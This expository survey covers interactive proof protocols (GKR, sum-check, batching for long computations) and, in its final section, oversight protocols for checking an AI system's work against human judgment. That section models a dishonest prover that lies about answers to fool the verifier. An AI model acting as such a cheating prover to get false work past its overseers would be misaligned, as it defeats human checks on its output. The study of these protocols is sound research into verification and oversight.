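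V₁(z) = 3 + 12z and V₂(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + ab

For example, the last input has the binary number 11, and V₂(1, 1) = 5. Since there is only one output gate, its formula doesn't need a z:

45 = Σ (1 − p)q · V₁(p)·V₁(q), summed over p, q = 0, 1

For gate labels p and q, the wiring polynomial (1 − p)q is 1 only at p = 0 and q = 1, the two gates that the output gate reads. The prover keeps p as a variable X, sums over q, and sends 15(1 − X)(3 + 12X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 45 and 0. The verifier draws p = 2, where the polynomial equals −405, or −1 modulo 101. The prover then sends −27X(3 + 12X), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the same −405. The verifier draws q = 3 and gets −3,159, or 73 modulo 101.

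The prover now states that V₁(2) = 27 and V₁(3) = 39, and the verifier checks that (1 − 2) × 3 × 27 × 39 = −3,159. To merge the two claims, the prover sends 27 + 12t, which gives 27 at t = 0 and 39 at t = 1. The verifier draws t = 4, which leaves the claim that V₁(6) = 75.

No gate has the number 6, but the formula still works. It combines both gates of layer 1, with weights 1 − 6 and 6:

V₁(6) = (1 − 6)(1 + 2) + 6(3 × 5) = −15 + 90 = 75

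The sum-check for this layer has four variables, since p and q now have two bits each:

| Open bit | Honest message | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Random point | New value to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit of p | 70X² + 35X − 15 | −15 + 90 = 75 | 2 | 335 = 32 |
| Second bit of p | 7X² − 39X + 32 | 32 + 0 = 32 | 3 | −22 |
| First bit of q | 32X² + 64X + 42 | 42 + 138 = 180 = −22 | 4 | 810 = 2 |
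| Second bit of q | −5X² + 7X | 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 | −90 = 11 |

The random points are p = (2, 3) and q = (4, 5), and the prover states the values 14 and 34. At these points, the wiring polynomials equal 150 for addition and −480 for multiplication. The verifier calculates 150 × (14 + 34) − 480 × 14 × 34 = −221,280, which is 11 modulo 101, as required.

On the line from (2, 3) to (4, 5), V₂ is 4t² + 16t + 14. The verifier draws t = 6, which gives the point (14, 15) and the value 254, or 52 modulo 101. It then computes V₂(14, 15) from the four inputs, gets 1 + 28 + 15 + 210 = 254, and accepts because the values match.

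### Error and cost

A prover that enters a layer with a false value has to be lucky to leave it with a true one. If gate numbers have m bits, the sum-check covers 2m variables with degree at most 2 in each. If both values stated in step 2 are true, the prover must have been lucky in the sum-check, which has probability at most 4m/|F|. If one of them is false, the polynomial along the line must be false too. It has degree at most m, so a random t fails to expose it with probability at most m/|F|. Over all layers,

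the probability that the verifier accepts a false output is at most 5mD/|F|.

The original protocol writes gate numbers in a base larger than 2 and sums over the gates of layer i as well, which allows wiring polynomials of higher degree. If that degree is at most δ and gate numbers have m digits, the bound is 7mδD/|F|. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* gives a computer-checked proof of the central part of such an argument and a proof on paper that connects it to the verifier.

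The original theorem gives the prover time polynomial in S and the verifier time n · poly(D, log S). Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, states sharper costs for circuits of polynomial size:

- **Prover:** time polynomial in S.
- **Verifier:** time of order n + D, apart from logarithmic factors.
- **Rounds:** of order D log S.

For a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates each, the sum-checks take 4,000 rounds, and the prover sends about 14,000 numbers. With a prime near 2¹⁰⁰, these numbers take up less than 200 kilobytes, and the verifier accepts a false output with probability below 1 in 10²⁶. Running the circuit would take about a hundred million operations.

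### Why wiring and depth matter

At the end of each sum-check, the verifier has to evaluate the wiring polynomials at a random point. Reading a list of all the wires would take as long as running the circuit, so the wiring must follow a pattern. In the four-input circuit, gate z reads gates 2z and 2z + 1 of the next layer. In binary, the numbers of these two gates consist of the bits of z followed by a 0 or a 1. For a larger circuit with this pattern, the wiring polynomial is

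(1 − pₘ)qₘ · Π [zⱼpⱼqⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(1 − pⱼ)(1 − qⱼ)], multiplied over j = 1, …, m − 1

For a layer of a million gates, the verifier can evaluate this with fewer than 200 additions and multiplications.

The theorem covers all *log-space uniform* circuits, which a program can print using only about log S bits of memory. The wiring of such a circuit need not have a short formula, so Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum let the prover state the values of the wiring polynomials and prove them with another run of the protocol. This works because any computation that uses so little memory has a shallow circuit with very regular wiring. Goldreich simplifies the construction by using a universal circuit that first builds the intended circuit and then evaluates it. The universal circuit's wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate the wiring polynomials without the prover's help.

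If a circuit has no regular pattern, the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials before it knows the input. The points it needs depend only on its own coin tosses, so it can toss the coins early, compute the values in time polynomial in S, and store them in a short list. It can use the list for only one proof, because the prover learns the points during that proof.

Depth is the main limit because the verifier does some work for every layer. Adding a million numbers one after another takes a circuit of depth 999,999, and the verifier saves no work. If the circuit instead adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, its depth is 20. GKR therefore suits computations that many processors can share, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

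Any polynomial-time program has a circuit of polynomial size, but the circuit may be about as deep as the program's running time. In that case the verifier saves memory but not time, using only O(log n) bits. With this result, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum settled an open question about which problems a verifier with so little memory can check using public coins.

A program that uses s bits of memory for t steps has a circuit of size 2^O(s) and depth of order s log t. GKR therefore gives another proof of Shamir's theorem, with a prover that takes time 2^O(s). This improves on the classical prover's 2^Ω(s log s), but is still exponential in s even if the program takes few steps. In protocols for long computations in little memory, the prover's time scales with t instead.

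### Provers that keep pace with the circuit

A prover whose running time is polynomial in S can still be impractical. If it follows the formula literally, it goes through every pair of gates in the next layer, or 10¹² pairs for a layer of a million gates. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced the prover's time to order S log S in the first implementation, published in 2012. Nearly all the terms are zero because each gate reads only one pair, so their prover goes through the gates instead of the pairs in each sum-check round. The number of rounds per layer is of order log S.

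In 2013, Thaler reduced the honest prover's work to order S, where S is the circuit's size, for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. In 2019, Tiancheng Xie and colleagues published Libra, a system that does the same for every layered circuit.

The first is to store the values of a polynomial in a table and shrink the table after every round. When the verifier sets a variable to r, the prover combines each pair of entries u and v that differ only in that variable into (1 − r)u + rv. In the example, V₂ starts as the table 1, 2, 3, 5. Setting the first bit to 2 leaves two entries, −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 and −2 + 2 × 5 = 8. A table with a million entries takes about a million such steps in total, since the number of entries halves each round.

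The other idea is to deal with p and q one after the other. For multiplication gates, the sum over pairs equals

Σ V(p)·h(p), summed over p, where h(p) = Σ mult(z, p, q)·V(q), summed over q

The prover fills in the table for h in one pass over the list of gates. It then runs the sum-check over p with two tables that shrink by half each round. Once p is fixed, it does the same for q. Addition gates work similarly, so the total time is proportional to the number of gates.

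This speed matters for neural networks, which consist mostly of layers of additions and multiplications. According to *zkComposer* (2026), modern systems for proving machine-learning computations use GKR. These systems let a client check that a provider ran the model it promised. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) represents each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as one layer of the circuit. The parties agree on the model beforehand, and sum-check connects each layer to the one before it.

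Neural networks usually compute with rounded numbers, while GKR needs exact arithmetic in a finite field. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) adapts the protocol to complex numbers of limited precision. The verifier accepts small deviations in each check, but the tolerances must be wide enough to allow honest rounding errors and narrow enough to reject a seriously wrong output. The honest prover still runs in polynomial time, and the paper gives a faster version.

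An AI agent can also play the prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 100 proof tasks, 40 of which, including evaluating circuits with GKR, require several rounds of interaction. Each task has a hidden structure that makes an efficient solution possible, and the agents could write and run code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in an average of 21 of the 40 interactive tasks over three runs, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra in about 9.

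In a run that Shu and colleagues analysed in detail, Sol failed 16 interactive tasks, although it had found the right method in 8 of them. It mishandled the protocol or the tools in 7 of the 16. So even when an efficient honest strategy exists, an agent may not be able to find it or carry it out correctly within the time limit.

### Counting cliques

Some problems don't need a layer-by-layer protocol. In a network of people, a *clique* of size t is a group of t people who are all friends with one another. A list of its members certifies that a clique exists, but no one knows of a comparably short certificate that a network has none. *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2018) uses a single sum-check to prove that a network has no clique of size t, for any fixed t.

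Let χ(u, v) be 1 if u and v are friends, and 0 otherwise. The protocol uses the sum

Σ Π χ(vⱼ, vₖ)

The sum runs over all choices of people v₁, …, vₜ, and the product runs over all pairs j < k. A term is 1 if the chosen people form a clique and 0 otherwise, so the total is 0 exactly when there is no clique. Each clique appears in every possible order, so the total is t! times the number of cliques. The same protocol can therefore prove how many cliques there are.

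To use sum-check, the parties number the people in binary and replace χ with its low-degree extension. Each person's number has log n bits, so the sum has t log n variables. At the end, the verifier evaluates the extension of χ once for each pair j < k, and each evaluation takes one pass through the list of friendships. The verifier's time is therefore almost linear in the size of the network. The prover's time is of order nᵗ, up to logarithmic factors.

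For triangles in a network of 1,024 people, there are 30 rounds and each message is a polynomial of degree at most 2, so the prover sends 90 numbers to prove a statement covering about a billion possible triples. The prime has to be larger than nᵗ, which is about a billion here.

Writing the numbers in base h instead of base 2 reduces the number of rounds by a factor of log h but increases both parties' work by a factor of about h. If h is a small fixed power of n, the number of rounds no longer grows with n.

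The clique prover does more work than the best known algorithms for finding cliques, which use fast matrix multiplication and take fewer than nᵗ steps. The gap is only polynomial for fixed t. Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski constructed a single-message proof that the prover can produce about as fast as the best known algorithm finds cliques. But the message's length and the time to check it are both roughly the square root of that algorithm's running time, whereas the total communication in the interactive protocol is only polylogarithmic in n.

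Goldreich and Rothblum also extend the protocol to a fixed number of alternations. An example is the claim that for every group of t people in a network, someone outside the group is friends with none of them. To test whether such a person exists, the verifier uses random parities: it picks a random subset of all people and asks whether the number of such people in it is odd. That number is always 0 if no such person exists and odd with probability 1/2 if one does, so O(log n) independent tests are enough. Each test is a sum, so sum-check can handle it.

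A short random seed determines these subsets, and the parties compute membership in each with a low-degree polynomial, which keeps the verifier's time almost linear. Each additional quantifier over the network multiplies the prover's work by a power of n, so the method works only if the number of quantifiers stays fixed as n grows.

### The ceiling on doubly-efficient proofs

Every problem with a doubly-efficient proof is solvable in randomized polynomial time, because the verifier could run the honest prover's program itself. These proofs can therefore save the verifier work only on problems that are already feasible for the prover.

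Goldreich adds that any problem with a doubly-efficient proof can also be solved in an almost linear amount of memory. A verifier that runs in almost linear time exchanges at most an almost linear number of bits with the prover, so a program can go through all possible conversations one at a time within that much memory, as in the proof that interactive proofs reach no further than PSPACE. A problem that can be solved in polynomial time but requires n² bits of memory, for example, has no doubly-efficient proof.

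Every problem with a doubly-efficient proof has an algorithm that uses little memory and an algorithm that is fast, but the first may take exponential time and the second may need a lot of memory. Nobody knows whether every such problem has a single algorithm that is fast and uses little memory. It is also unknown whether every problem with both kinds of algorithm has a doubly-efficient proof.

Arguments avoid the restrictions on depth and memory. Joe Kilian's 1992 argument system provides doubly-efficient arguments for every problem in randomized polynomial time. It relies on hash functions for which no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Doubly-efficient arguments are still limited to problems in randomized polynomial time.

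### Removing the interaction

GKR takes thousands of rounds for a large circuit, which is inconvenient over a network. A method by Yael Kalai and Ran Raz reduces this to one message in each direction. It uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique that lets a client look up a database entry without revealing which one.

The verifier chooses all its random points in advance and hides them in its queries. For each message of the original protocol, the prover prepares a table of its replies to all possible points, and the verifier privately retrieves the one it needs. The table doubles in size with every random bit the reply depends on. In GKR, each reply depends only on the last O(log S) random bits, so the tables have polynomial size. Earlier protocols for PSPACE would need exponentially large tables. The result is an argument, because a prover with enough computing power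 could break the cryptography and discover the points.

Practical systems more often use the Fiat–Shamir method, which gets the random points by hashing the prover's messages. The prover can then write the proof without a verifier, and anyone can check it. The method is sound for suitable protocols if the hash function behaves like a random function, but every real hash function is a fixed program.

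In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this difference matters for a natural class of protocols based on GKR, some of which are used in practice. An attacker who can choose the computation can produce proofs of false statements that the verifier accepts, whichever hash function the protocol uses.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the situations it requires are still highly contrived. This assessment is more convincing when the client chooses the program than when a service proves the results of programs written by strangers. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to such systems, in which a program generates the statement to be proved. He also proves that the system can block the new attack with a simple change,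 by computing its first random point from the generated statement instead of the program that generated it.

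## Efficient provers for long computations in little memory

GKR's verifier does some work for every layer of a circuit, so it saves little work when the steps of a computation must run one after another. Many such computations, including a search through every line of play in a game, need little memory. Shamir's theorem covers them, but the classical prover's work depends on the number of possible memory states, no matter how quickly the program finishes.

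Here T is again the number of steps a program takes, S is its memory in bits, and n is the length of its input. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, describes as an open problem the ideal result, in which, for every program, the prover runs in time polynomial in T and the verifier runs in time proportional to S plus the length of the statement. Even a verifier that runs in time polynomial in S and n would make IP = PSPACE doubly efficient. Goldwasser and colleagues also asked for an honest prover whose memory stays polynomial in S.

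### Two circuits for the same program

One of the two ways to apply GKR to such a program is to use a circuit that carries out the steps one after another. The prover is then fast, but the verifier saves no work compared with running the program itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues' shallower circuit computes, for every pair of memory states, whether the program gets from one to the other in one step, then in up to two steps, four steps and so on. With 1,000 bits of memory, there are 2^2000 pairs. The verifier takes only n · poly(S) time, but the prover takes poly(T · 2^S) time, which is polynomial in T only if S is at most proportional to log T.

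The introduction to Chen and colleagues' paper gives 2^O(S) as the verifier's time. This appears to be a slip, because the original theorem and *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) both give it as the prover's time.

### Many short claims instead of one long one

Newer protocols let the prover run the program and write down its memory state at regular intervals. With λ intervals, the claim that the program goes from its starting state to a given final state in T steps becomes λ claims, each covering T/λ steps. If the long claim is false, at least one of the short claims is false. For T = 2³² and λ = 256, there are 256 claims, each covering 2²⁴ steps.

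Checking all of these claims separately takes as long as running the program. Following one randomly chosen claim down to a single step fails, as it does in a circuit, because there may be only one false claim at each level.

Random checks work much better when many claims are false. If d out of k claims are false, a random sample of 10k/d claims misses all of them with probability about 1 in 22,000. The newer protocols therefore *batch* the claims. They force a prover with even one false claim to make errors in at least d places, and then continue with only about k/d claims.

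The table shows how long a computation can be when the verifier's time and the program's memory are both polynomial in n. The first entry comes from *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016). The last column uses hidden constants of one and an input of 2¹⁶ bits (8 kilobytes). Logarithms are base 2.

| Protocol | Longest computation, T | T for n = 2¹⁶ |
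|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues, 2016 | n^((log n)^δ) for a small δ > 0 | 2²¹ if δ = 0.1 |
| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | n^√(log n / log log n) | 2³² |
| Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | n^(log n) | 2²⁵⁶ |

The 2016 protocol still has an advantage for programs that run in polynomial time. According to Goldreich, for any constant δ > 0, it needs only a fixed number of rounds, and the verifier's running time is of order n + S²·n^δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of rounds grows exponentially as δ shrinks. The verifier's time is almost linear in n if S is below √n, and Goldreich asks whether the same is possible for programs whose memory is linear in n.

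### Batching conversations

The protocols from 2016 and 2025 batch *unambiguous* interactive proofs. In such a proof, the prover has only one correct reply at each point, and if it gives any other, the verifier will almost certainly reject in the end.

The k proofs run side by side, and the verifier asks the same random questions in all of them. For each question, the prover sends only a short checksum of its k replies. If it departs from the correct replies in just a few of the proofs, the checksums commit it to the replies it chose, and at least one of the resulting conversations will almost certainly be unacceptable. To avoid this, the prover has to deviate in many proofs, and then a random sample of the proofs will include one where it did.

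The verifier still has to check that the hidden conversations are acceptable. In the 2016 protocol, the prover reveals selected positions from all k conversations, which takes at least k bits. Berger and colleagues instead have the prover use GKR to prove that the conversations are acceptable without revealing them.

Repeating the reduction causes another difficulty, because by then the prover knows all the old questions and can invent replies that fit them. The verifier therefore restarts each conversation from every earlier round with fresh questions, which creates ℓ versions of a conversation with ℓ rounds. The 2016 protocol combines these into one conversation that is ℓ times as long, and the factor accumulates with each repetition. Berger and colleagues treat them as ℓ separate conversations, and the next random sample removes most of them.

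### The 2026 protocol

Chen and colleagues batch the claims about the program directly. Memory states do not depend on the verifier's questions, so their protocol does not need to restart conversations.

Suppose there are k claims, each stating that the program gets from one given memory state to another in t steps. The prover makes a table with one row per claim. Each row contains the claimed starting state, the states at regular intervals and the claimed final state. The verifier never sees the whole table unless k is small. The protocol then takes four steps:

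1. The prover sends checksums for every column of the table.
2. The table contains kλ claims about t/λ steps each. The two parties run the whole protocol on these shorter claims. The result is a simple test that the table should pass, which the verifier does not apply yet.
3. The prover gives a *proof of proximity*, which shows that the table is at least close to one that matches the checksums and passes the test. This leaves the verifier with about k/d rows and a new test for them.
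4. The parties run the whole protocol on the claims in these rows. This time, the prover also has to show that the intermediate states pass the new test.

When t is small, the step-by-step circuit is shallow, so the parties run GKR on it. When k is small, the prover sends the table itself, and the parties proceed directly to the shorter claims.

The checksums are sums with different weights. Suppose a column contains the numbers 3, 8, 5 and 1. Its plain sum is 17, and the sum with each number multiplied by its position is 3 + 16 + 15 + 4 = 38. Suppose another column differs from this one in a single entry and has the sums 18 and 40. Its sums are larger by 1 and 2, so the differing entry must be the second, which is 9 instead of 8.

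Any change that leaves both sums the same must alter at least three entries, as in 4, 6, 6 and 1. With 2d suitable sums per column, two different columns with the same checksums differ in at least 2d + 1 entries. The checksums for the whole table contain about 2dλS numbers, regardless of how many rows the table has.

The proof of proximity begins with GKR, which turns the conditions on the table into statements about its low-degree extension at random points. The parties then fold the table repeatedly. In each fold, they cut it into an upper and a lower half, shuffle the rows of the lower half, and combine each upper row with a lower row using random weights. If at least d rows of the original table would have to change to meet the conditions, then at least roughly d rows of the folded table would too. Without the shuffling, errors in the two halves could fall on the same rows of the folded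 table.

With 1,024 rows and d = 32, five foldings leave 32 rows, each combining 32 original rows. The prover sends these 32 rows, and the verifier checks that they meet the folded conditions. If the original table was far from meeting its own conditions, the rows sent must differ from the correct ones in many places. The verifier therefore picks a few places at random, and each gives it a statement about only 32 rows of the original table.

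### Why one false claim is enough

Suppose one of the k claims is false. Call the table that the program really produces from the claimed starting states the *true table*. It exists even for false claims, because a deterministic program has only one possible sequence of states from a given start. A cheating prover can send any checksums it likes, which leaves two cases:

- No table within d rows of the true one matches the checksums. The true table is then already far from meeting the conditions in the proof of proximity.
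- Some table within d rows of the true one matches the checksums. There can be only one, since two such tables would differ in at most 2d entries per column. The prover has thereby committed itself to this table before the test exists.

In the second case, the verifier can use the checksums of the outer columns to check that the committed table has the claimed starting and final states. If all the table's shorter claims were true, together they would make all k original claims true. At least one shorter claim must therefore be false, and the test from step 2 almost certainly rejects the table. So no table within d rows of the true one both matches the checksums and passes the test.

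In both cases, the true table is therefore far from meeting the conditions, and the rows selected in step 3 almost certainly fail their new test. The originally false claim may not be among them. But even if all the selected claims are true, the program's real intermediate states fail the test, so the prover must defend a false statement in the next run.

### Counting the calls

Each run of the protocol can start two further runs, one with shorter claims and one with fewer claims. Take d = λ for simplicity, and suppose that T = λ^ρ. Shortening the claims divides their length t by λ and multiplies their number k by λ, while sampling divides k by λ. Starting from a single claim, the protocol reaches claims about single steps after shortening them ρ times.

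A sequence of these moves works like a string of brackets. Shortening opens a bracket and sampling closes one. The number of claims can't fall below one, so no bracket can close before it opens. The number of ways to arrange ρ pairs of brackets under this rule is the *Catalan number*

C_ρ = (2ρ)! / (ρ!(ρ + 1)!)

which is less than 4^ρ. For three pairs, for example, there are five arrangements. Up to smaller factors, the Catalan number limits how many runs the protocol needs.

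The choice of λ involves a trade-off. A larger λ means fewer levels but longer messages, since the checksums contain about λ²S numbers when d = λ. For a computation of 2⁶⁴ steps, the rough totals are:

| λ | Levels, ρ | Catalan number | Catalan number × λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴ | 16 | 35,357,670 | 9 billion |
| 2⁸ | 8 | 1,430 | 94 million |
| 2¹⁶ | 4 | 14 | 60 billion |

The best choice is roughly λ = 2^√(log T), which makes ρ equal to √(log T). The verifier then runs in time 2^O(√log T) · S², apart from factors that depend on log S and the permitted error, and the number of rounds is also 2^O(√log T). The prover runs in time polynomial in T and S. If T is at most n^(log n), then 2^√(log T) is at most n, so the verifier runs in polynomial time.

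### What blocks the full result

The full result would need a verifier that runs in time polynomial in S and n even when T is close to 2^S, the number of possible memory states. For such T, the factor 2^√(log T) in the 2026 protocol becomes 2^√S, which is 2¹⁰⁰ when S = 10,000.

The earlier method reaches its limit sooner because each level of batching lengthens the conversation that the next level has to batch. In Berger and colleagues' protocol, each level multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n, and the length of each message by the number of rounds and a further power of log n. After r levels, the messages have length (log n)^O(r²), which is polynomial in n only while r is at most of order √(log n / log log n). Each level can lengthen the computation by a polynomial factor in n, which gives the bound in the table.

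If better batching only doubled the communication at each level, it would raise this limit to T = n^O(log n), but no further. After r levels the communication would have grown by a factor of 2^r, which is polynomial in n only if r is O(log n). Each level can still extend the computation by at most a polynomial factor, since the prover has to send that many intermediate states.

Going further would require *rate-1* batching, in which k proofs together take only 1 + o(1) times the communication of one proof. Chen and colleagues expect this to be difficult.

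Chen and colleagues' own protocol is also limited to computations of length n^O(log n), because nearly every run starts two more and the number of runs grows like 4^ρ. If each run started only one more, about 2 log T runs would be enough even with λ = 2, and the full result would be within reach. They consider their direct construction the more promising route to longer computations, but do not show how to remove the second run.

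### Efficient compared with what?

Researchers use "efficient prover" in two senses. Goldreich requires the prover's time to be polynomial in n, so the computation itself must also run in polynomial time. Kalai, Berger et al., and Chen et al. require only that the prover's time be polynomial in T, however large T is.

For n = 2¹⁶, the difference is between 2³² steps, which take a few seconds on an ordinary computer, and 2²⁵⁶ steps, which would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. Yet a prover that needs 2²⁵⁶ steps counts as efficient in the second sense. For example, a program that tries all 256-bit keys to show that none of them decrypts a certain file needs little memory, so the protocol covers it, but no honest prover could finish the search.

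For a quantified formula with 256 variables, the 2026 protocol offers no advantage over Shen's if the underlying program tries every assignment to the variables. That program takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps, and a careful prover in Shen's protocol needs only about that many evaluations. The new protocol helps when there is a much faster program. If that program solves the formula in 2⁴⁰ steps with 1,000 bits of memory, the prover's time is polynomial in 2⁴⁰ instead of 2²⁵⁶.

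A running time polynomial in T can still be much larger than T. A prover that takes T² steps would need 2⁸⁰ steps for this formula, or about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. Berger and colleagues' prover takes time T · poly(n), which makes it competitive in the stricter sense used for practical solvers, though only for their shorter computations. The 2026 prover also records every memory state the program passes through. For 2⁴⁰ steps and 1,000 bits, this takes about 137 terabytes, so the protocol does not provide the low-memory prover that Goldwasser and colleagues wanted.

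The protocol is also far from practical for the verifier. For T = 2⁶⁴ and an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the parameters in the proof make λ about 2,300, and sampling begins only when there are more than 10¹⁷ claims. The claims become short enough for GKR before then, so the prover would send about 6 × 10¹⁶ intermediate states. If each state had 1,000 bits, the verifier would receive more bits than the program has steps.

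Even with better constants, the factor S² in the verifier's time would rule out most modern solvers, which store large numbers of learned clauses. A solver with one gigabyte of memory has S = 8 × 10⁹, so S² is 6.4 × 10¹⁹. At a billion steps per second, it would have to run for about 2,000 years before checking its answer this way took fewer steps than rerunning the solver.

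## Proofs about computations that consult human judgment

The protocols so far require a claim that is completely specified in advance as a formula, circuit or program. Many claims about an AI system's work can't be specified this way. For example, whether a contract is acceptable depends on what a lawyer would say about its passages, and nobody can write down the lawyer's judgment as a circuit. Complexity theorists therefore treat the person as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions. The verifier is still a fast program and may question the person, but each answer takes time and money, so it should ask far fewer questions than the full computation would.

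### Questions nobody can answer

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. Suppose the formula contains O(x, y), the person's answer to the question with binary number xy. If the random point is x = 5 and y = 7, the verifier needs O(5, 7), but the only questions are 00, 01, 10 and 11.

The low-degree extension of the answers has a value at the random point, but the verifier cannot compute it efficiently. If the four answers to two-bit questions are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the extension is x + y − 2xy, which equals −58 at (5, 7), or 43 modulo 101. If the person had answered 1 to question 11, the value would be −23, or 78 modulo 101. The value at a random point depends on every answer, and 30-bit questions have more than a billion answers. If the verifier lets the prover state the value instead, a cheating prover can state whatever number makes the final check succeed.

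No other method can fully replace the polynomials. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that if independent coin tosses determine the oracle's answers, then with probability 1 some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof. They had found this in two separate groups, which published first versions in 1990. Fortnow and Sipser had earlier constructed only one specially designed oracle with this property.

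The proof uses the claim that an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of length n have the answer "yes". A program can decide this in little memory by asking every question in turn and tracking whether the count is odd or even. For n = 100, a verifier that asks at most a million questions asks a typical one with probability below 10⁻²⁴. Reversing the answer to such a question makes a true claim false, but a cheating prover can send the same messages as before. The verifier can detect the change only if it asks that question, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

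Chang and colleagues also found a claim of this kind in coNP, and they extended their results to protocols with several cooperating provers. But one kind of interactive check still works with every oracle. The prover gives the state at the midpoint of the computation, the verifier picks one half at random, and they repeat this until a single step remains. The verifier checks that step itself, querying the oracle if necessary. An honest prover always passes, but the verifier may catch a false claim about T steps with probability as low as 1/T. Polynomials would make detection almost certain, but the verifier can't use them when the computation consults an oracle.

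### Irving's heuristic

Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed the "random oracle hypothesis", which holds that relationships between complexity classes that are true relative to almost all oracles are also true without one. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, is a counterexample because the two classes differ relative to almost all oracles. The failure of a theorem relative to a random oracle is therefore little evidence about ordinary computations.

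In AI oversight, however, the computation being verified itself queries the oracle, which represents human judgment. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute therefore proposed the heuristic that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativize, whereas debate between two competing provers still covers all of PSPACE when they and the verifier share an oracle.

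Irving allows for exceptions. "Non-relativizing result" has no exact definition, and someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. The heuristic also concerns settings where something like a person does the verifying. Noga Amit and colleagues, by contrast, train models to prove their answers to a verifier that is an ordinary program, so polynomials can still be used. Passing the test is also not enough, because an oracle shared by all parties represents the limits of human intuition but not the machine's limits.

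A random oracle is also a pessimistic model of a person. A lawyer who rejects a clause will probably reject a near-copy of it, while a random oracle's answers to similar questions are unrelated. Impossibility results for random oracles rule out protocols that work for every possible judge, but a protocol might still work for real people by exploiting patterns in their judgments.

### No general saving

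The claim about odd and even counts involves exponentially many questions. A contract might need only 10,000 judgments, which a prover could handle, but in general the verifier cannot get by with a few hundred. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024), which appeared at the Theory of Cryptography Conference in 2025. For every time bound t, they found computations that query a random oracle and run for t steps, but for which the verifier's number of queries must grow in proportion to t. Extra rounds do not help, and neither does giving the verifier time polynomial in t for its other work.

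Odd and even counts illustrate the reason here too. Suppose the claim is that an odd number of 10,000 passages are acceptable, and the verifier asks about 500 of them. It misses a randomly chosen passage 95% of the time. If the honest prover convinces the verifier with probability 2/3 when the claim is true, then when the claim is false, a cheating prover that lies about one random passage convinces it with probability at least about 62%.

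The result also covers arguments, because the cheating prover only runs the honest prover's program and reverses one answer before the program receives it, which takes no more work than the honest prover does.

Barbara and colleagues proved a related bound for claims that some w passes a test. If w has t bits, the prover's messages must have a total length proportional to t, even if the verifier may ask polynomially many questions, so in general the prover can do little better than send w.

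### Spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) avoids the lower bound by restricting the claims to those about robust computations. A computation that asks ℓ questions is *ε-robust* if changing at most εℓ of the answers never changes its output. Changing an answer may also change later questions, but only the answers changed directly count toward this limit.

In their main example, a language model writes a long legal contract, and its developers need a training label without having someone read the whole document. Suppose a full evaluation takes 10,000 judgments and its result survives 2% wrong answers, which is 200. The simplest protocol is an argument:

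1. The prover carries out the evaluation, lists all 10,000 questions with their answers, and sends a short hash that commits it to the list.
2. Using Kilian's argument system, it proves that it knows a list which fits the hash and leads the evaluation to accept. This is an ordinary computation, because the list replaces the lawyer.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε = 100 random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the lawyer. It rejects if any answer differs.

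If 200 or fewer answers on the list are wrong, they cannot have changed the result. If more than 200 are wrong, 100 checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 684 checks, that probability falls below one in a million.

Chen and colleagues also give proofs that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These again use a proof of proximity, so the verifier needs only a few entries of the list, which it must get from the prover. It can check an answer by asking the lawyer, but it must also confirm that the question would have come up in the evaluation. If the questions are fixed in advance, it can do this with the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol.

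If the questions come in d levels, each depending on the answers before it, the verifier works backwards with a proof of proximity for each level. Robustness protects only the final result, so a few wrong answers at one level could lead to many different lists of questions at the next, and a cheating prover could choose among them late in the conversation. To prevent this, the prover commits itself at the start by sending checksums of every level, as in the newest protocol for long computations.

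The table gives the number of questions the verifier asks, leaving out constants, logarithms and the extra questions needed to reduce the error. The last column is for 10,000 judgments, ε = 2% and d = 5.

| Assumption | Sound against | Verifier's questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | all provers | 1/ε | 50 |
| Robust, d levels of questions | all provers | d/ε | 250 |
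| Robust, any number of levels | limited provers | 1/ε | 50 |
| Low-degree oracle | limited provers | 1 | 1 |

With 200 levels, d/ε is 10,000 and the proof saves no questions, while the argument still needs only about 100.

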